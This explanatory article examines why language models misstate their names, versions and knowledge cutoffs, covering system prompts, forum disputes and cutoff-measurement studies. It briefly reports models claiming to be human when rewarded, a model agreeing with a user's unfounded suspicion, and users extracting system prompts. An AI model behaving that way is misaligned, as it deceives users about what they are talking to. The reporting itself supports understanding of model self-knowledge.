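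More broadly, Variengien suspects that these models' picture of themselves comes more from descriptions of earlier models in the pretraining text than from their own behaviour. Training puts them through millions of practice tasks, many of them very hard, but they seem to keep no memory of what this showed about them. His explanation would account for why their guesses err towards the past, though his experiment did not test it.

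### Which old names come up

The blogger who estimated the pretraining runs also looked at which older model a model names when pressed to identify itself without any other information. Successive OpenAI models named GPT-4, then GPT-4o, briefly GPT-4.1, and most recently GPT-5 or just "ChatGPT". Claude models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a long time, and more recent ones named Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The blogger thinks both companies trained on conversations from their own chat apps. Users of these apps usually talk to the current model, whose name is in the system prompt, so conversations from each period would contain the name of that period's model. The conversations could have reached the training data directly or through users who posted them on the web. The blogger considers text the companies generated internally a less likely source, because they could easily keep the model's name out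 of it.

This is one author's inference from a pattern of names, and the author warns that parts of the analysis could be completely wrong. Ordinary web text could produce much the same pattern, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most discussed models of their time, and people wrote about them in articles, forum posts and code as well as in copied conversations. The pattern could also come from old identity examples left in the post-training data, or from internally generated text from which nobody removed the names.

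The theory that the names come from chats doesn't easily explain the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's app ran Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in between, so chats from that period should have led some models to give those names. At least one model did give one of them. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, selected Claude Opus 4.5 and asked what model it was. It called itself Claude Sonnet 4 and, on other occasions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

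A model can learn an exact label such as `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` from public text, because developers write it in the `model` field of every program that calls Sonnet 4, and many of them publish their code. The Antigravity user was suspicious because the answer included this label. The user thought that a model that was only guessing would have said something vague, such as "a Claude model", so the label must have come from the software. But a model that has seen an old label many times can reproduce it exactly, so a precise self-report is no more likely to be true than a vague one.

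In the probing study, models sometimes gave the name of another company's model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, regularly identified itself as GPT-4. The blogger doubts that Anthropic deliberately distilled GPT-4 and suggests that old ChatGPT conversations are still in Anthropic's training data, or that Sonnet 5 inherited the name through data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The large amount of public writing about GPT-4 would be a simpler explanation.

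OpenAI's models, by contrast, never named another AI company's model in this study, although one briefly claimed to be a Tesla Model S. That result doesn't hold for every question and language. In the 190-model test, one OpenAI model called itself Google Assistant in French, and one said in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it.

A follow-up experiment found a similar imbalance. When the blogger asked models to answer identity questions as some other model would, Claude models reproduced the measured quirks of OpenAI's models 68% of the time, while OpenAI's models reproduced Claude's only 8% of the time. This fits Claude models having been trained on ChatGPT conversations, but it also fits people having published more ChatGPT conversations than Claude conversations.

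### Why developers don't simply train the name in

Teaching a model its name takes little training data. Ai2 used only a couple of hundred prompts to teach Tülu 3 its identity, so a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI could easily add as many examples that state a model's full name and version.

Developers may sometimes train a model to know its version. The Antigravity user found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Opus 4.5, gave its name correctly in the same program. Sonnet 4.5 cannot have learned that name from its pretraining text, for the same reason that Fable 5 could not. Unless Antigravity's prompt supplied the name, Anthropic must have trained it in, but this is one user's report.

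The most obvious obstacle to teaching a model its version number is timing. A company may not decide whether a model is version 5.1 or 5.5 until it has seen how good the model is, and by then it may have finished most of the post-training. If it trained in a provisional number and then changed its mind, it would have taught the model the wrong version. Liang writes that companies assign the final name and version after training, which is plausible for version numbers. But he goes too far in concluding that a model never learns its own name in training, since many models reliably give their family name without being told it in the prompt.

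Unlike a family name, a version number also goes out of date. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 firmly to say "Fable 5" and then built Fable 5.1 by training the same weights further, it would have had to remove the old number as well as teach the new one. Any old examples it missed would lead Fable 5.1 to misreport its version, perhaps very consistently. A company that trains in only "Claude, made by Anthropic" avoids this, but its model has to guess when someone asks for more detail.

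The developers' statements describe the problem more than they explain why a model names a particular version. In the Antigravity discussion, a reply that appears to come from Google's staff calls the wrong answer expected behaviour. It says that models often guess from their training data unless the prompt contains the exact version, and that Opus and Sonnet 4 probably share similar data. A reply in another Google forum thread, *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, attributes the problem partly to the long system prompts that programming tools add, and says that wrong identities and cutoffs are known across the industry. Google did not train Claude, so both replies are informed guesses about another company's model.

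The maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models say that a model's own statement of its cutoff is unreliable because the models are not trained to identify themselves. But the Qwen2.5 models never got the name "Qwen" wrong in Chinese in the 190-model test, so they were almost certainly trained on it, and the remark probably concerns details such as versions and dates.

The prompt format of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a `model_identity` field for the model's name. Whoever runs the model fills in this field and can change the name without further training.

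## Identity supplied by the system prompt

A developer that hasn't trained a model to state its full name can write the name into the system prompt and update it on the day of a release.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, and they stay in English even on translated pages. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the prompt from Fable 5's release on 9 June. The prompt gives some facts about Claude "in case the person asks", starting with "This iteration of Claude is Claude Fable 5". It then places the model in "a new Mythos-class model tier that sits above Claude Opus in capability" and lists the latest models in the other tiers, at that point Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, with their API labels. It also tells Claude that users can switch models, so earlier messages giving another name may be accurate.

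Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "share the same underlying model", but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safety measures, and only approved organisations can use it. If the two products run on identical weights, training cannot teach the model which name applies in a given conversation, so only the prompt can supply it.

Anthropic reuses most of its system prompt text from one model to the next. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses the same sentence to name the model, with the version updated. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared the published prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and found that they differed only in the model information and one full stop.

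Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a version dated 9 November that identifies the model with the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5". Its list of recent models now has five entries, with "(the currently selected model)" after Opus 5, so the model doesn't have to work out which entry it is.

The same prompt also describes events from after Opus 5's training data ended. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic notes in the prompt that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

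### OpenAI, xAI and Google

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, keeps Grok's prompts in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July 2025 Willison criticised xAI for updating the folder by hand. xAI had blamed a line in the system prompt for a run of antisemitic replies from Grok, and that line did not appear anywhere in the published history. A published prompt may therefore not be the one that is running.

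Public knowledge of OpenAI's system prompts comes mostly from users who got ChatGPT to recite them. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) covers one such text, which introduces ChatGPT as "a large language model based on the GPT-5 model". Zei33's *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A* gives another, from September 2025, which tells the model to say "GPT-5" when asked what model it is and adds "If the user tries to convince you otherwise, you are still GPT-5." Willison has remarked that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it to stop. By that reasoning, if the September text is real, GPT-5 had probably been giving in to users who disputed its name.

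These extracted prompts are weaker evidence than Anthropic's pages because they rely on a model's own account of its prompt. *System Prompt Open*, a public collection of prompts extracted from 45 commercial models and coding tools, warns that some models confuse their own identity while reciting. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, for example, sometimes began with the known opening of GPT-4's prompt. The collection treats agreement between repeated extractions as a sign of reliability, but a model can repeat the same wrong text every time.

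A prompt that a user extracted from Grok in April 2025 opens with "You are Grok 3, built by xAI", according to phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*. There is less evidence about Google's Gemini app. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports extracting a prompt from GPT-4o that began "You are ChatGPT", and prompts with similar openings from other models.

### Prompts that are missing or incomplete

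When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was, it correctly answered that it was Claude, created by Anthropic, but gave no version. In the app, the system prompt would have supplied the name "Claude Opus 4". The version was missing from the API answer because Anthropic does not apply its app prompts to the API.

Models with less identity training can do worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash "Which version of Claude are you?" with no model name in the system prompt, both accepted the false premise and answered that they were Claude 2.0.

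A prompt can also name the product but not the model. This probably explains part of *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, the forum thread about Google's programming tool Antigravity in which Claude Opus 4.5 gave the names of older Sonnet models. Another participant suggested that Anthropic's own site puts the model's name in the prompt, while Antigravity does not. Someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that they had tried the question in Antigravity and got the answer "I'm Antigravity", which correctly names the product but doesn't identify the model.

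The user had also asked Claude the question on Anthropic's site, where it answered "Sonnet 4.5". The user took this as a sign that Antigravity might not be running Opus. But that answer most likely named the model selected on the site, and it could not show what Antigravity was running.

The staff member told users to trust the menu, saying that Antigravity's servers strictly enforce the choice of model. The user later reported that the model now consistently answered "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and asked whether Google ever substituted a cheaper model. The new answer doesn't settle this, because an Opus model without a version in its prompt might guess "3.5 Sonnet", and so might a Sonnet model that Google had substituted. The staff member's statement is the only evidence of which model ran, and it comes from the company whose conduct was in question.

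### Prompts that go out of date

A prompt can be accurate when the developer writes it and wrong days later. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) has an entry from 28 May that calls Opus 4.8 the newest Claude model and the most advanced one available to the public. Fable 5 came out 12 days later. In an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's prompts, Sonnet 4.5's list of current models omits Haiku 4.5, whose own prompt is on the same page. Sonnet 4.5 could not have detected the omission.

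Anthropic revises older system prompts, but its revisions can miss outdated statements. The 9 November entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models. Opus 5's prompt of the same date lists Opus 5.5, but a few paragraphs later it quotes Anthropic calling Opus 5 its "next-most-capable model" after Fable.

None of these lines gave a model the wrong name. That mistake is more likely in other companies' software, where anyone may be able to change the model setting without updating the name in a long, rarely reviewed prompt.

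### When the prompt gives a false name

A false name in the prompt can change more than the answer to "Which model are you?" *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, by Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji (September 2025), reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the main task, a word-association test, the model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war". It writes one of the names after each word. The score is the share of words for which the model pairs its own name with a positive word or the rival's name with a negative one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

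The researchers first tested the models on the companies' public websites, with 80 fresh queries for each pairing. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured themselves, with average scores between 0.87 and 0.98. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o test through the API, with 240 queries per pairing, the preference disappeared, and GPT-4o scored 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini.

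They suspected that the website's prompt was telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and that the API version simply didn't know. To test this, they added a single line to the system prompt, giving the model either its true name or the rival's:

| Model and rival | Score when the prompt gives the true name | Score when the prompt gives the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
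| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

GPT-4o favoured itself again when the prompt gave its true name, but almost always favoured a rival when the prompt gave the rival's name. Gemini 2.0 Flash also favoured Claude when the prompt called it Claude, but had no clear preference when the prompt called it GPT. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families behaved similarly, though in some cases the false name only weakened their original preference. The effect extended to "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, so training data about Kingo could not explain the preference.

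To test the alternative explanation that any mention of ChatGPT brings up positive associations, the researchers used prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT". These prompts often increased the preference for the other model, whereas they should have increased the preference for GPT if mentioning the name were enough.

Another explanation is that the model was playing a role to please whoever wrote the prompt. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's bias did not change. This test is less convincing, because an instruction to be unbiased doesn't cancel the instruction to be ChatGPT. A model could follow both by playing a ChatGPT that believes it is fair. If the assistant is always a character of some kind, as Marks and colleagues argue, it isn't clear how playing ChatGPT would differ from being ChatGPT.

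The experiment is strong evidence that models without a firm identity take on whatever name the prompt gives them, and that their preferences change with it. According to the paper, the effects also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. A company that renames its chatbot could therefore unintentionally change which products the chatbot recommends. However, the paper is from September 2025, and newer models do not always accept a new name. Kimi K3, for example, took on the name "Claude" in only half of Berczi and Kim's runs.

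Even an accurate identity can have unwanted effects. In July 2025 xAI explained why Grok 4 had been looking up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's founder. According to xAI's account, reproduced by Willison, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But because it identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, it searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

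### When the model rejects a true name

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In the forum thread *Selecting Claude 3.5 or 3.7/thinking but actually getting Claude 3*, a user reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified themselves correctly at the start of a conversation, but as Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, after a few more prompts.

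Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the correct answer in its input. Its reasoning trace quoted a line from Cursor's prompt, "The assistant is an intelligent programmer, powered by Claude 3.7 Sonnet". The trace continued, "But from my standard training, I know I'm Claude 3 Sonnet", and concluded that the prompt was wrong.

The user had not written that line and suspected Cursor of passing off an old model as a new one. When the user asked whether this was a fair assessment, the model agreed. Another user complained that they had wanted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model replied that it performed poorly because it was Claude 3. Neither reply is evidence of which model was running, since the model was going along with what the user had just suggested.

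Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff replied that users were getting the models they had selected. The name "Claude 3" appeared often in Claude's training data, they explained, and Claude had not been trained to identify itself as version 3.5 or 3.7. The first user rejected this, claiming to have tried more than 500 prompts and found a "100% correlation" between "Claude 3" answers and bad output. The user also reported that these answers appeared in long conversations, and sooner at peak hours, while more than 100 prompts on Anthropic's own site had produced none.

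Cursor's explanation is incomplete, since its prompt did supply the version and the model's first answers were right. The model's answers probably changed because the conversation grew long. Willison has noted that a system prompt is often longer than a user's short first message. After several long exchanges about code, the conversation is longer than the prompt. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and arranged for reminders. Models also tend to do worse work in long conversations, so length could explain both the bad output and the wrong name, without any switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

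The comparison with Anthropic's site is also weak, because the site has a different prompt and the user doesn't say how long those conversations were. Conversation length would not explain the peak-hours pattern. Cursor sending requests to a cheaper model when its servers were busy would explain it, but the user gave no counts or logs. Some of the questions in the thread also made a wrong answer more likely. For instance, a model that follows the instruction "Ignore your introduction parameters" would disregard the only text that contains its version.

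Differences in prompting and training may explain why GPT-4o accepted a false name while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a true one. In the GPT-4o experiment, every query was a new conversation, and the name was stated directly, as in "You are ChatGPT". Cursor's line described a programmer and mentioned the model in passing, among detailed instructions about formatting and code. Claude also had a specific competing answer from its training, while GPT-4o, asked through the API, seems to have had hardly any answer of its own. The alleged GPT-5 prompt, which repeats the name and anticipates an argument from the user, looks like an attempt to deal with failures like Claude's.

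### Errors, personas and concealment

Sometimes a chatbot gives a name other than its model's because its operator wants it to. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* describes prompts that turn Grok into an anime girlfriend called Ani, a therapist or a conspiracy theorist. When Grok introduces itself as Ani, it is using a persona that xAI assigned. A chatbot that says "I'm Antigravity" is probably also using a persona assigned by its operator.

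An operator may not want customers to know whose model it uses. A chatbot that says it can't discuss this is withholding the fact without misreporting it, whereas naming a different maker is a misreport. Some models go further and deny being AI. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?* and found that all of them hid that they were AI when an operator instructed them to. Seven also claimed to be human without that instruction when the task rewarded it.

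A user who sees only the answer usually can't tell whether a misreported identity comes from an error, a persona or an instruction to conceal the model, because the difference is in the prompt. Published prompts help where they are available. Anthropic publishes them for its chat apps but not for its coding tool Claude Code or its office tool Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

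## Knowledge cutoffs, and why models misstate them

When Claude Haiku 4.5 called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LangChain's forum, it also said it was last updated in April 2024. Anthropic publishes two dates for Haiku 4.5, both in 2025. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is, roughly, the date at which its knowledge stops, but developers and researchers use the phrase for several different dates, so an answer can be right by one definition and wrong by another.

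### What a cutoff date refers to

The *training data cutoff* is the date of the newest text in the model's training data. The *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the same date or an earlier one. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines it as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Developers choose and publish both dates. The *effective cutoff* is the date after which tests show that the model's knowledge declines. Outsiders can estimate it by questioning the model.

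Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives February 2025 as the model's reliable cutoff and July 2025 as its training data cutoff. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* suggests why they differ. Anthropic used public web text up to February 2025, along with non-public data from other companies and data from labelling services. The later material probably came mostly from these other sources, which contain little news. Haiku 4.5 may therefore have trained on text written in July 2025 without learning what happened that month.

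A user who looks up the date may find only one of the two. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up until July 2025 but doesn't give the February date. If Haiku 4.5 answered "February 2025", the user might wrongly conclude that it had misreported its cutoff. The answer "I know about events up to July 2025" would match the page but would probably be false.

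The gap has closed for newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both dates, and Fable 5.1 has June 2026 for both. An October 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic later gave the same month for Fable 5.2.

### Effective cutoffs and "Dated Data"

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. This date can differ from source to source, which a single published cutoff doesn't show. For example, a model with a 2023 cutoff might have learned mostly from 2022 versions of the tax code, and a user who relied on the published date would get outdated tax advice.

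They measured the match with *perplexity*, a standard score for how badly a model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each small piece of the text, given the pieces before it. Perplexity is the geometric mean of one divided by each probability. If a text has four pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 8 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options. Text that a model has seen many times usually has a low perplexity.

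Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores in each month, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point was often broad, so they advise treating the result as a range of dates.

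They also tested the method on a source whose old items don't change, using 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020 for the models whose web data ended then, so the method found the right date.

The Wikipedia results were less consistent. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, three early open models, best matched the March 2020 version, which was in their training data. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they best matched versions from around 2019. FalconRW's developers had removed Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still best matched a version from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

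To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched the open training datasets, nearly four trillion tokens of text, for passages that resembled the Wikipedia articles. They found two main problems. First, developers get much of their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects pages in batches, and a 2023 batch contains many pages that nobody has updated for years. Second, developers try to delete duplicates, but they often miss versions of an article that differ by a few sentences. A training set can therefore contain one current version of an article and many old ones.

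The study covered open models with data from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have improved their filtering since. The method also requires the probability the model gives to each piece of a text, so it can't be used on most commercial chatbots.

### Measuring a cutoff with a quiz

Anyone can ask a commercial chatbot questions about dated events and see after what date its answers get worse. The blogger who estimated Anthropic's pretraining runs in September 2026 did this with eight-option multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's lists of daily events, such as those in the United States in 2025.

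A model that knows nothing will still get about one question in eight right, so the raw accuracy overstates what it knows. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy *a* will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/8. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*a* − 1/8) / (7/8)

Here is the calculation for five invented months:

| Month | Accuracy | Calculation | Share known |
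|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | (0.80 − 0.125) / 0.875 | 77% |
| 2 | 78% | (0.78 − 0.125) / 0.875 | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.875 | 54% |
| 4 | 35% | (0.35 − 0.125) / 0.875 | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | (0.14 − 0.125) / 0.875 | 2% |

The model's accuracy falls over about two months, so the cutoff depends on the threshold the tester chooses. The model correctly answered about 76% of questions about the first two months. If the cutoff is the last month with at least half that accuracy (38%), it is month 3. If a third is enough (25%), it is month 4, which barely meets the threshold.

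The monthly estimates are also noisy, because one question a day gives only about 30 questions a month. An accuracy of 35% on 30 questions is compatible with the model knowing anywhere from roughly 6% to 45% of that month's answers. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that knew none of the answers but could always rule out four of the eight options would score 25% on average, and the formula would estimate that it knew 14% of them.

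According to the blogger's quiz, all Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onwards know about events until about the end of December 2025. This is close to the published cutoff of January 2026 for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models know about events until about late February 2026, close to their published cutoff of 16 February. The method is less reliable for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which the blogger ran at a low reasoning setting, appeared to know about future events, but it made so many errors throughout that there was no clear drop in accuracy.

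Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its published cutoff is May 2026, but it knew no more about recent events than the models with a January cutoff. The blogger got the same result after changing the types of question and after testing the model's knowledge of recent software package versions. The questions could probably detect knowledge of events after January, since they detected knowledge of February events in GPT-5.6.

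The best explanation may be the one that fits Haiku 4.5, that there was little later data or it was specialised. But Anthropic lists May 2026 as Opus 5's *reliable* cutoff, the date through which its knowledge should be extensive, so the published date would then be misleading. A reader of the post asked whether companies might train models to hide recent knowledge. The quiz cannot rule that out, though Anthropic would have little reason to hide the knowledge while publishing the later date. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on Opus 5.

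### LLMLagBench

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions that require a written answer. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and chose by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model to answer "I don't know" instead of speculating.

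The same DeepSeek model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers then ordered the scores by date and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden drops. PELT divides the series into stretches and measures how far each score lies from the average of its stretch. Adding more divisions always improves the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty. The tester doesn't have to choose the number of drops in advance.

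For xAI's Grok 4, the drop came in late 2024, which matches its published cutoff of November 2024. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. When asked for its cutoff, however, Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early. The error was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which gave September 2021, although its published cutoff was July 2024 and its measured cutoff was September 2023.

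Refusals complicate these measurements because a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date. The model will then seem to lack information about those events even if its training data covered them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals as well as scores.

Some models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and added more selective data afterwards. But in their results, the scores of Moonshot's Kimi K2, Google's Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also fell within the same eight days of February 2023. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time, so the cause is more likely something in the questions or in the web text that all four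 collected.

The researchers used January 2025 as the published cutoff for Sonnet 4. In 2025 Anthropic also published March 2025 for Sonnet 4, and described it as the point up to which the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable. A researcher who checks the model's self-report against only one of these dates could therefore mark the other wrong.

### Why the stated cutoff is wrong

A model's own knowledge cutoff is almost never in its pretraining text, for the same reason that its version name isn't. Unless the model learns the date in post-training, its answer is a guess or an inference from what it can recall.

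A model that infers its knowledge cutoff from how much it can recall tends to pick too early a date, because people go on writing about events for years. Suppose an event prompts 100 web pages in its first month and 20 in every month after that. When a company collects its training data, an event from two years earlier will have about 560 pages and one from the final month only 100. The data therefore always has less about the last months before the cutoff.

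When a model guesses its cutoff, it often repeats an older model's. ChatGPT's early replies often gave a cutoff of September 2021, and many of those replies are on the web. Copying is a simpler explanation for gpt-oss-120B's answer than the two that Pęzik and colleagues consider, that OpenAI trained the model to be very cautious about its knowledge or that the model is bad at assessing its own knowledge. Haiku 4.5 may have done something similar when it gave April 2024. It identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the benchmark found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge ended in March 2024, only a month earlier.

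Newer post-training data can instead push the answer later. The blogger also asked each model for today's date, with no clues in the prompt. The answers mostly followed the quiz cutoffs, but some models with the same quiz cutoff gave different dates. Opus 4.7 gave the earliest, Sonnet 5 a later one, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 the latest. The blogger thinks post-training on more recent material made the date later without adding much knowledge of events. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with the smallest model giving the earliest date. The smaller models might have inherited an older date if OpenAI distilled them from older copies of the larger one.

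This would make the date a model assumes partly a habit, learned separately from the facts. It would also explain how post-training could lead a model to state a cutoff later than its effective one. But the blogger inferred the training history from the dates, and no developer has confirmed it.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

A model with the wrong date in its weights might still recognise, question by question, whether it knows an answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 30 October 2026) tested this on 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, comprising monthly economic figures, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Its authors work on *backtesting*, in which researchers ask a model to "predict" past events and compare its predictions with what happened. A backtest is worthless if the model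 already knows the outcome.

In one task, the model chose a value, such as the US inflation rate for June 2023, from up to four options. In another, each value appeared twice, once paired with the claim that the model knew it and once with the claim that it was guessing, so a single choice showed both the model's answer and whether it claimed to know it.

The researchers had to adjust for questions that a model could get right without remembering anything. Economic figures often barely change from month to month, so they left out the 47% of numerical questions that could be answered by repeating the previous month's value. Answering "unchanged" would have been right for 78% of the interest-rate decisions, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. After these adjustments, 1,340 facts remained, and random guessing would score about 27%.

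| Model | Facts answered correctly | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The strongest models knew more than they claimed, while the weakest claimed to know far more than they did. The first two columns are not quite comparable, because the share of claims covers all 2,226 facts and the accuracy covers only the 1,340, so the last two columns are better evidence. GPT-5 was nearly always right when it claimed to know a fact, but it was also right 61% of the time when it said it didn't know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly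 "guessed" 55.51 dollars. Users can therefore put some trust in GPT-5's claims to know a fact, but much less in its denials.

Some of those correct guesses could come from following a trend, since the researchers removed only the simplest kind. But when GPT-5 denied knowing a fact, it was still right 75% of the time within the period its knowledge covers and 33% of the time after it. Guessing from trends should work about as well in both periods, so most of the difference must come from memory.

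The researchers also compared when a model's accuracy fell with when it stopped claiming to know things. For GPT-5, both happened in the third quarter of 2024, matching its published cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know things until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its published cutoff is December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues put its effective cutoff at October 2023. The 2021 and 2023 dates can both be right, because a model may remember a widely reported shooting from 2023 but no exact share prices after 2021. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a separate effective cutoff for each source.

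Qian and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the threshold they chose. Lowering it from half to a third shifted the dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one calendar quarter, but widened the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claimed cutoff from one quarter to six. The result for GPT-4o is therefore much less certain.

### Why a model misjudges today's date

A model also needs to know today's date to judge how old its knowledge is, and its weights don't contain that date. A model can stay in use for a year or more after its release. Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, and Anthropic has promised not to retire the model before 15 October 2026. By then, its knowledge will be about 19 months old. A model that assumed today's date was close to its cutoff would be wrong for as long as it was in use.

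In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, wrote on X that the model would not accept that it was 2025, accused him of trying to trick it, and dismissed his evidence as fake. Karpathy then realised that he hadn't turned on web search. Once he did, the model found the date and accepted it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a wrong sense of the date can make a model reject true statements. A model that takes the year to be 2024 has some reason to treat news from late 2025 as invented, especially if its developer has trained it to resist users who make false claims.

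When a model gives today's date correctly, the date was usually in its input. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller, and it gave the correct date in all seven attempts although they had not supplied it. GPT-6 and Kimi K3, reached through the same reseller, did not give the correct date. A *chat template*, the text that a developer's software wraps around every conversation, can also add the date. Phan and Nguyen cite research by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which changing only this date moved scores on tests unrelated to time by up to 14 points.

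### What a date in the prompt changes

Telling a model the date does not guarantee that it will use the information. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models with questions about the reform and found that at least 20 knew about it. They then asked these models plainly which province an old ward (a small local district) belonged to. Fourteen of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers, still relying on the old map although they had learned the new one.

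Mentioning the reform in the question, or just adding "as of" a given month, usually got the models to give the new answer. Eight of the 20 models reached 100% when the question mentioned the reform, and six did so with the date alone.

Putting today's date in the system prompt worked much less well. Phan and Nguyen tested 12 models with reasoning turned off, on questions that gave the ward and district but not the province. With "Today is" and the date in the system prompt, ten of the 12 still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31% for Claude Opus 4.7. Moving the date into the question as an "as of" phrase helped all eight models that the researchers compared directly, although the improvement for Tencent's HY4 was too small to be certain. With reasoning turned on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave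 only the old province.

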